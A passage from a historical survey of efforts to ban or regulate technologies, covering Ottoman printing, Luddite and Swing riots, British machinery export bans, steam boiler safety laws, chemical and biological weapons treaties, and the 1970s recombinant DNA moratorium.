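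Coşgel and colleagues offer an answer. In their model, people can use a new technology to a degree $\theta$, from 1 (no use) to $\theta^*$ (the use that makes society richest). Output is $S_0\theta$, and the ruler collects a share $\beta_0 e^{\gamma\theta}$ of it in taxes. His revenue is therefore

$$R(\theta) = \beta_0 S_0\,\theta e^{\gamma\theta}$$

The number $\gamma$ measures the technology's effect on the ruler's legitimacy, meaning his subjects' willingness to obey and pay. If $\gamma$ is negative, more use of the technology makes society richer but reduces the ruler's share, and his revenue peaks at $\theta = -1/\gamma$. The table uses invented values of $\gamma$, with $\theta^* = 3$, and sets revenue without the technology at 100.

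| Effect on legitimacy | No use | Partial use ($\theta = 2$) | Full use ($\theta = 3$) | Ruler's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight damage ($\gamma = -0.2$) | 100 | 164 | 201 | Allow it |
| Moderate damage ($\gamma = -0.5$) | 100 | 121 | 110 | Allow some uses |
| Severe damage ($\gamma = -1.5$) | 100 | 45 | 15 | Suppress it |

Coşgel and colleagues argue that printing in Arabic script could have badly weakened the Ottoman sultans' claim to rule. The sultans relied on religious scholars to tell Muslims that the claim was legitimate, and the scholars' authority came from teaching texts in person. Cheap books would have let people learn without them. Kings in western Europe depended less on the Church by 1450, and a printer expelled from one country could move to another. Guns strengthened the sultans by helping their soldiers conquer land and collect taxes, and the Ottomans began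 using them within decades of first encountering them in the 1380s. By the eighteenth century, the religious establishment had lost much of its standing and the sultans relied more on local notables, so a Turkish press was less dangerous to them.

The contrast with guns is the best part of the argument, because it rules out a general Ottoman hostility to new technology. But nobody can measure $\gamma$ for a fifteenth-century sultan, and it is easy to choose a value that fits whatever he did. The prohibition that the theory explains may also never have existed. The theory is more persuasive about the licence of 1727, which allowed the press for some uses but not for the scholars' own subjects.

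Schwartz makes the more basic objection that historians who ask why the Ottomans did not print usually assume print would have transformed Ottoman society as they believe it transformed Europe. Without that assumption, slow adoption may need no special explanation, and the case is poor evidence that bans on technology either work or ruin the countries that impose them.

The exclusion of religious books lasted 75 years and is much better documented than the supposed ban. It was easy to enforce while the empire had so few Turkish presses.

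## Steam power and machinery in the Industrial Revolution

Steam power is the clearest general-purpose technology among the historical cases. By the 1830s steam engines drained mines, ran cotton mills and moved boats and trains, and thousands of firms owned them. No government seriously tried to ban steam power. Workers tried to stop particular machines, many of which ran on muscle, horses or water. Britain tried to keep its machinery from foreigners, and legislators made rules for boilers, mills and road engines. The safety and labour rules came late, but they achieved more than the attempts to stop machines or keep them in Britain.

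### The Luddites

In March 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking into workshops and smashing knitting frames. They claimed to follow a General Ludd, who probably never existed. The knitting frame was more than two centuries old, and the knitters objected mainly to employers who cut their pay and used the frame to make cheap, shoddy stockings. When the movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812, workers there attacked newer machines that trimmed woollen cloth or wove cotton.

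Parliament sided with the owners. It had repealed old restrictions on wool-finishing machinery in 1809, and in March 1812 it made frame-breaking a capital crime. Many knitters wanted a bill to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it a few months later. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men for murder, robbery and an attack on a mill.

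Attacks continued on and off until 1817. The Luddites won some short-lived wage increases and drove some machines out of particular towns. After they wrecked John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough in 1816, he moved his business to Devon. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later.

### The Swing riots

Farm labourers may have had more success. Threshing, which loosens grain from its husk, had provided up to half of their winter income, but a horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying the machines, often in the name of an equally fictitious Captain Swing. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson and attacks on officials. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government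 commuted.

Historians had long disagreed about how much the machines mattered, because the harvest was poor, poor relief was under strain and many villagers had lost their common land. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, set out to measure it. They searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of parishes with one or more. Their basic equation for each parish $p$ is

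$$\text{Riots}_p = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Machines}_p + \text{controls} + e_p$$

Each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish. The controls include population density and distance from the first riot.

This could still mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type, which farmers did not choose. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each recorded machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034).

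That number is implausibly high for one machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one, so there may have been about nine machines for each one on record. Dividing the estimate by nine gives roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is much more plausible. The assumption about soil also looks reasonable, because parishes with heavy and light soil had similar levels of unrest before 1830.

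The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match but the forest has to be dry.

It is less clear whether the riots slowed adoption. The abstract of a 2017 working paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas, but the published article omits this finding. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé also thought that the machines did not return on the old scale. Many farmers had little reason to resist the rioters, since a machine saved them wages but they then had to support unemployed labourers through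 local taxes. Even so, steam-driven threshing was common by the 1860s, so the riots probably delayed mechanisation by a generation at most.

### Britain's export bans

The British government used troops to protect machines from British workers, and it also tried to keep those machines from foreigners. Parliament banned the export of knitting frames in the 1690s and outlawed recruiting skilled workers for foreign employers in 1719. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists later acts that covered textile machinery, metalworking tools, and equipment for making paper, glass and pottery. The bans did not stop the trade in steam engines, which Boulton and Watt, the leading makers, sold abroad throughout this period.

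Skilled workers were the main constraint on the spread of machinery, because drawings and parts were of little use without someone who could turn them into a working machine. Foreign governments and firms therefore recruited such workers. *On Early Technology Transfer*, published by ERIH, a network of industrial heritage sites, describes how John Holker, a Manchester man working for the French government, spent decades collecting samples and enticing workmen to France. Americans set up societies in the 1780s to encourage skilled immigrants, according to *Economic Independence*. Samuel Slater, who had managed an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and by the end of 1790 had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, built largely from memory.

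Enforcement was weak. Jeremy recounts that customs officers in Boston asked Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, how he had got out of England with his tools without swearing a false oath. He quoted a satirical poem's claim that the man who imposes an oath is responsible for it, and the officers laughed and wrote it down. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's research, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even buy insurance.

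It is hard to estimate how long the bans delayed the United States. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in England in 1771, so Slater was about twenty years behind. But those years included the American War of Independence, and American investors had little capital and few mechanics. Jeremy's study of Philadelphia, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, attributes the timing to markets and technical limits as well as to official efforts to help or hinder the transfer. The bans therefore explain only part of the gap. They did even less to hold back France, which kept obtaining British workers and machines despite the act of 1719, according to *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*.

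British opinion was divided too. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* reports that many industrialists objected to losing foreign customers and feared the bans would push other countries to develop their own machines. Exporters make the same argument about export controls today.

In 1824 Parliament allowed skilled workers to emigrate but kept the ban on exporting many machines. An engineer could legally go to France and build a machine that he was barred from shipping there. Officials considered applications to export machinery for another two decades, until Parliament ended the ban in 1843. Jeremy concludes that the policy had become increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite much ingenuity by the officials.

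### Steamboat explosions

American steamboats posed a different problem, because almost everyone wanted them but their boilers kept bursting. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848. Several states passed safety laws from 1826, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these had almost no effect because they applied only to travel within each state.

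Engineers did not know why boilers exploded. In the early 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out, and its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water in the boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen, and showed that a boiler could burst violently without a sudden rise in pressure. In 1836 the Institute gave Congress a draft law with technical standards for boilers.

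After the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in 1838 and killed 151 people, Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which left out nearly all the Institute's standards. It required a boiler inspection every six months, but the inspector, whom the boat's owner paid five dollars, only had to give an opinion that the boilers were "sound and fit for use". Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and “The Democracy”*, a history of early American regulation, describes how captains could choose the port with the most lenient inspector. The act relied mainly on punishment after accidents. Crew whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, but juries were reluctant to convict. Prosecutors brought only 18 federal cases in the first ten years and won nine, and six of those convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled.

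The 1852 act for passenger steamers worked differently:

- Salaried inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at up to 165 pounds per square inch, one and a half times the highest working pressure allowed for a high-pressure boiler.
- Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach.
- Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which inspectors renewed yearly and could revoke for negligence.
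- Nine supervising inspectors made common rules and heard appeals, and an owner who failed inspection in one district could not simply try another.

An official count found 1,571 deaths in the five years before the act and 315 in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the true number before the act was half as large, deaths fell by more than half.

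Langlois and colleagues studied a longer period. They checked newspaper counts against ship directories and estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers. The table gives averages of their yearly rates per 100 million miles travelled by passengers and crew.

| Years | Federal law in force | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | None until October 1838 | 3.4 | 29 |
| 1839–52 | 1838 act | 0.9 | 8.8 |
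| 1853–60 | 1852 act | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 act made no measurable difference to the trend in boiler safety, although these averages alone would suggest that it deserved most of the credit. Boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s as builders improved their methods. The 1852 act did reduce explosions, and in 1853 the rate was 77 per cent below what the earlier trend predicted. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to 42 per cent because the predicted rate kept falling. The 1852 act seems to have brought forward many safety improvements that would have come anyway.

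The estimate comes from an unpublished first draft with only eight years of data after the act. Better water pumps and gauges were also spreading around the same time, so the estimate may overstate the act's effect. A critic in the Claremont Review of Books goes further and credits such gains mostly to better technology rather than to inspectors. Better technology explains the long decline but not the sudden drop in 1853. Langlois and colleagues themselves suggest that federal research may have mattered more than the rules. The effects of the research and the rules are hard to separate because the 1852 act finally required much of what the Institute had recommended.

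### Boilers on land

The steamboat acts did not cover factories, where an explosion usually killed fewer people at once. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company writes in its own history that factory owners expected boilers to explode and kill a worker or two. The company opened in 1866 and combined insurance with inspection, so it lost money if its inspectors were careless. British companies had already tried this. According to *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an association in Manchester at first inspected boilers without covering any losses, and a company founded in 1859 was the first to add insurance. The Hartford company's standards became common specifications for American boilers, but owners did not have to buy its insurance. American boilers were still exploding about once a day in 1897.

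In 1905 a boiler explosion flattened a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then adopted boiler rules, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced a national code. Some boiler makers opposed its limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. The code had no legal force until legislatures adopted it. Today 49 states and every Canadian province have written parts of it into law, according to ASME. Volunteer experts keep revising the code, so legislators don't have to set technical details such as the thickness of boiler plate.

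### The Factory Act of 1833

Britain's rules for mill owners covered workers rather than machinery. Parliament limited children's working hours in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819 but left enforcement to local magistrates, some of whom were mill owners or their friends. The Factory Act of 1833 covered most textile mills. It barred children under nine from working, except in silk mills, and limited the working week to 48 hours for those under 13 and 69 hours for those under 18. It also provided for four government inspectors, who could enter any mill and fine its owner.

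Four inspectors could not watch some 3,000 mills. They also had trouble establishing children's ages, because England did not register births until 1837 and many parents needed the wages. Doctors certified ages by appearance, and a dentist proposed using teeth. But the inspectors reported regularly to the government, and their evidence supported stricter laws, including an 1844 act that made owners fence dangerous machinery. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that child labour in textile mills was already declining before 1833 and that the 1833 act only sped up the decline. If so, its effect was much like that of the American steamboat law. The numbers of mills and steamboats kept growing under both laws.

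### Stopping a technology and shaping its use

Owners had more reason to accept safety rules than bans. A steamboat owner who passed inspection kept his boat and probably gained passengers. Western owners wanted the government to take over inspection and pay for it, and Mashaw reports that owners of exempt vessels later asked to be inspected. A cloth maker who gave up his machines to satisfy the Luddites would have lost business to rivals in the next county. The export bans also required British machine makers to turn away customers while foreign makers learned the trade.

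Rules on use can still come close to a ban. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam vehicles on roads to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had some reason for concern, since heavy traction engines frightened horses and damaged roads. But the speed limits also applied to light petrol cars, which appeared in Germany twenty years later. Parliament dropped the national red-flag requirement in 1878, and in 1896 it exempted light vehicles from the old rules and set them a new limit of 14 miles an hour.

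The act, which people often blame for Britain's late start in making cars, was probably one cause among several. It could have held back petrol cars for only about a decade, and France and Germany also had better early engine makers. It affected steam vehicles more, because they lost thirty years in which someone might have made them lighter and faster. Parliament acted early, so the usual complaint that rules come too late does not apply here. But it had one kind of vehicle in mind and was slow to change the rules when a different kind arrived.

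When safety rules come late, more people usually die, and those who died had little say in the timing. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply that boiler explosions killed 1,557 people on the western rivers from 1839 to 1852, while the weak act was in force and the Franklin Institute's draft was available. If Congress had adopted the stronger rules in 1838 and prevented half of these deaths, nearly 800 people would have survived. Children worked in cotton mills for about sixty years before an inspector visited. Farm labourers who lost their winter threshing work got no compensation, and those who lived far from a manufacturing town had few other ways to earn a living.

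## Chemical and biological weapons

Chemistry and biology spread through industry and medicine even more widely than steam power did, and governments never seriously tried to hold back either science. Instead, they banned some uses of chemical and biological weapons in war, and decades later they banned possession too. Almost every state has joined these bans and most have kept them, but the Soviet Union, Iraq, Syria and Russia have each broken at least one.

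### The Hague declaration of 1899

In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (1899), governments meeting at The Hague promised not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread harmful gas. This was the first ban on such projectiles, and none existed yet. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *Norms and Deterrence*, say delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. The promise applied only in wars between parties to the declaration, and it lapsed if a non-party joined the war.

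In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, in Belgium. The next month a British minister conceded in Parliament that the terms of the 1899 Hague declaration covered only projectiles, but argued that its object was obviously to prohibit the gas, however it was spread (Hansard 1915). Germany argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. The loophole probably made little difference, because both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. Gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers by the end of the war.

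### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

After the war, officials considered controlling gas at its source and decided they could not. Military advisers to the League of Nations reported in 1920 that limits on peacetime production would not stop armies from using gas, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, experts added that many war gases had growing peacetime uses. The American government overrode the experts and won a ban on use, but the treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines.

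At a 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the United States tried another approach and proposed a ban on poison gas exports. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes two objections. Nobody knew how to separate war gases from industrial chemicals, and countries without a chemical industry would have been at the mercy of countries that had one. By denying gas to some countries, an export ban would have given them a reason to build their own factories. Delegates therefore turned to a ban on use, which placed the same duty on every country. They included germ weapons at Poland's insistence.

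The resulting protocol, barely a page long, has no means of verification and allows members to make and stockpile the weapons. France declared in 1926 that the protocol would not bind it towards non-members or an enemy that broke the rules, and many other members made similar reservations. According to NTI, an American security organisation, these reservations in effect made the protocol a no-first-use agreement. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. When the Senate first debated it, Senator David Reed complained that it would force Americans to stab and shoot enemies whom they could have briefly blinded with gas.

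People who wanted to keep gas weapons unintentionally helped bring about the protocol. Chemical companies and army gas departments had wildly exaggerated the dangers of gas to win tariffs and budgets, and Price and Tannenwald argue that the resulting fear strengthened the demand for a ban.

### Why armies did not use gas in the Second World War

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and many people expected it to be routine in the next war. Japan used it in China, and Nazi Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps. But the armies fighting in Europe and the Pacific hardly used gas against each other, although they had large stocks.

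Fear of retaliation was one reason for restraint. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that the Allies would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on Soviet troops. Italy and Japan used gas on enemies who could not retaliate in kind. But deterrence does not explain American restraint in the Pacific, where Price and Tannenwald see no threat of retaliation and think gas would have been extremely effective against Japanese soldiers in caves. They also list later wars in which an army could have used gas safely and did not. Some of these cases are less clear than they suggest, since American troops used tear gas in Vietnam and French troops used toxic gas in Algerian caves. They also ask a harder question, which is why fear of retaliation would stop gas attacks when it did not stop either side from bombing cities.

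Gas also had practical drawbacks. It depended on the weather, burdened supply lines and did less harm to troops with masks. Legro's *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000) adds that Germany began the war with many of its newest agents unready for use, and then ran short of raw materials. Even so, planners took gas seriously. In a 1939 review, the British expected chemical troops to do more in a future war than in the last one. Poor military value can explain why armies were unenthusiastic, but it does less to explain such consistent restraint.

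The political scientist Jeffrey Legro puts more weight on armies' habits. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), he argues that armed forces seize on an enemy's provocation when it involves a kind of warfare they favour, and play it down when it involves one they dislike. On 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London by mistake, causing light damage. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 British bombers set out for Berlin. The Royal Air Force had been preparing for that kind of warfare for twenty years. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship at Bari, in Italy, and released the mustard gas it was carrying. About 1,000 civilians died in the raid and its aftermath, many of them from the gas, and the Allies tried to cover up the release. German commanders had also played down an incident in 1939,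 when Polish troops defending a bridge used gas against them. The commanders assumed that nobody senior had ordered the use of gas, and they stopped the Foreign Ministry from using it as propaganda.

British army officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with gas warfare, and the air force did not want gas to take up space in its bombers. German doctrine relied on speed, and gas slowed an advance. Legro studied seven cases of submarine, air and gas warfare, and found that military culture correctly predicted whether each would escalate. Three rival theories were right in only two or three cases. But seven cases is a small sample, and Legro judged the cultures himself. Culture is also hard to separate from usefulness, since the German army disliked gas partly because it did not suit the army's way of fighting.

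Price and Tannenwald think a moral taboo lay behind those habits. Legal and moral opposition kept gas from becoming a standard weapon, so armies never fully prepared to use it. The taboo also seems to have grown. Germany openly defended gas in 1915. Iraq used gas on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s but admitted nothing until the last year of the war, and even then said it supported the general ban. But the taboo gave much less protection to people the attacker called uncivilised. Italy, for example, claimed Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation.

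The explanations mostly reinforce one another. Stigma kept gas marginal in military planning, and officers who had never relied on it saw little reason to risk retaliation by using it first. Fear of retaliation was probably the main restraint between Britain and Germany. It mattered less in the Pacific, where President Roosevelt's dislike of gas may have been decisive.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

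In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Germ weapons act slowly and can spread back to the attacker, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Three years later, governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. It lets members keep microbes and toxins only in types and quantities that have a peaceful or protective purpose.

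The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member state that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused state may have a veto there.

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then greatly expanded its own programme. From the early 1970s an organisation called Biopreparat worked on weapons behind a front of civilian medical research. Together with military and other institutes, it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that American officials doubted but could not disprove. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible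 for the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections they had no way to find out. Inspectors might well have noticed a programme as large as the Soviet one, with its special buildings and test grounds. A small programme would have been much harder to detect, because vaccine makers and weapons makers can use much of the same equipment.

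Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said that inspectors would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets and research on defences against disease. This is the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe, but it involves commercial secrets as well as military ones. In December 2022 members agreed to set up a working group on compliance, verification and other improvements, according to an American statement, *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (EIN Presswire). In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the treaty, but he gave few details, and the convention still has no inspectors.

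### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in effect since 1997, has much stronger verification. Members must declare their weapons, weapons factories and many civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks the declarations, watches members destroy their weapons and makes routine visits to industrial plants.

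| | Geneva Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and stockpiling | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Declarations | None | Voluntary information on laboratories and outbreaks | Compulsory, for weapons and parts of industry |
| Inspections | None | None | Routine and challenge inspections |
| Suspected violations | No procedure | Complaint to the Security Council | OPCW can investigate |

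Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, at very short notice. The host cannot refuse, but it can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or negotiating which rooms the inspectors enter. This "managed access" is meant to let inspectors detect cheating without learning much else. No member had ever asked for a challenge inspection by 2025, so it had not been tested. A government that demands one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and its target may demand one in return.

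### The general purpose criterion

A treaty that only listed banned chemicals would not have covered newly invented ones, and many existing ones have ordinary uses. The convention addresses both problems with the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and amount that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The treaty's lists determine which chemicals members must declare and inspectors must monitor, but they do not limit the ban. Zanders traces the idea to the League's technical committees, which took up the problem that delegates had failed to solve in 1925. The biological convention uses the same approach.

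Under this rule, a water company may keep tonnes of chlorine, but chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army puts it in a bomb, even though it is on none of the lists. The Novichok nerve agent that Russian operatives used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on the lists either, but it was still illegal. Members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

The criterion's weakness is that inspectors can measure the quantity of a chemical but cannot observe what its owner intends to do with it. The Lilienthal board proposed a single international owner for uranium, but this was never an option for chemistry because thousands of companies depend on toxic chemicals. The criterion let them carry on almost as before, which helps explain why major chemical companies supported the treaty.

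### Stockpiles and violations

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, eleven years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline. These were the last of the stockpiles that the convention's members had declared, which totaled 72,304 tonnes according to the OPCW. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* reports that Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. The convention has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

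Japan still has to clear chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China and has missed four deadlines for doing so, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next deadline is in 2027.

Syria is the clearest case of a member hiding weapons. In August 2013 its forces killed hundreds of people, and by some counts more than 1,400, in a sarin attack near Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention the next month to avoid American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But it had not declared everything, and its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. OPCW investigators had no police powers and often could not get into sites they wanted to inspect, though they eventually identified those responsible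 for several attacks. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021.

Inspectors learned much more after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria had originally declared 26 sites, and the OPCW now has reason to suspect about 100 others. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In August they confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs, the first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, and 19 of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised about Syria's declaration were still open. OPCW members have since restored Syria's rights. In November the new government said it had given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to the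 Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

Russia poses a different problem because it is powerful and still denies any violation. It finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, months before the Salisbury attack, which led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero), from November 2026, also accuses Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. The convention allows police to use such agents but forbids them as a method of warfare. Britain wants the OPCW to identify who was responsible in Ukraine, and also raised unresolved allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan.

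Experts disagree about how these violations have affected the taboo. Price (2013) argued soon after the Damascus attack that the outcry and the denials on both sides had strengthened it. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* points out that the threatened air strikes never happened and that few of those responsible seemed likely to face trial. Price was right that governments still find chemical weapons shameful, but Assad used them again anyway.

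### Verification or limited usefulness?

The limited usefulness of chemical and biological weapons probably did more than verification to make the bans possible. The United States gave up germ weapons before any treaty required it to, and in 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons. The major nuclear powers agreed to give up both kinds, but they have kept their nuclear weapons because they think their security depends on them.

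Armies doubted the usefulness of germ weapons at least as much as that of gas, yet the biological treaty had the worse start, so usefulness cannot explain everything. That treaty provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme. Under the chemical treaty, Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons while foreign inspectors watched. The comparison is not entirely fair, because by then the Cold War had ended and Western governments were helping to pay for the destruction. Still, it is hard to believe that the United States and Russia would each have destroyed so much without a way to check on the other.

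Inspectors have been much better at confirming the destruction of large declared stocks than at finding what a government hides. A few hidden chemical bombs are of little use to a modern army fighting an equal, but they can be very useful to a government attacking civilians. The largest uses of chemical weapons since the First World War were by Iraq and Syria, according to ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), and both governments also gassed their own people. They found gas useful enough to accept the disgrace. The removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from Syria during its civil war may therefore be the best evidence that verification saved lives, although inspectors got in only after the threat of air strikes.

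## Genetic engineering and scientists' own moratoria

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 came after armies had seen what poison gas could do. In 1974, by contrast, a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms), even though the technique had not hurt anyone. Scientists have since asked for similar restraint over editing the genes of human embryos and over mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody can make yet.

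### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned him to object. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether the combination could give people cancer. Berg at first dismissed the worry, then talked to friends and colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

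By 1973 better methods had made it much easier to join DNA, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. Berg chaired the committee it set up. In a letter to the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues 1974), the committee asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. It also asked them to defer linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee called for an international conference and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

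The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had just developed the most important of the new methods, so the signatories were asking for a pause that would also restrict their own work. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Observing it was fairly easy because it covered a few kinds of experiment and lasted seven months, and scientists knew that a conference would soon discuss how to start again.

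### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now opposed the pause. Most participants agreed that the work should continue, with containment as strong as the estimated risk required. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues 1975) sets out four levels of containment.

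| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
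| High | Work that could create a severe danger to staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

As part of the scheme, biologists could breed weakened bacteria that were unable to survive outside the laboratory, so a spill would matter much less. Berg and colleagues thought that such strains could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, and that laboratories with good ones could relax some physical precautions. They wanted scientists to defer a few experiments altogether, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. They called their risk ratings interim and expected to revise them up or down.

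NIH (1976) issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976 and applied them to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to a summary of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. NIH had no power to fine or prosecute anyone, but it paid for a large share of the research and could withdraw its money. Other federal agencies soon agreed to impose the same conditions on the scientists they funded. Johnson (1982) reports in a briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, that most companies also chose to comply. They probably wanted to avoid tougher rules, because Congress was considering bills to license laboratories or stop the research until someone had assessed the risks. Two major bills got through committee in 1977 and 1978, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

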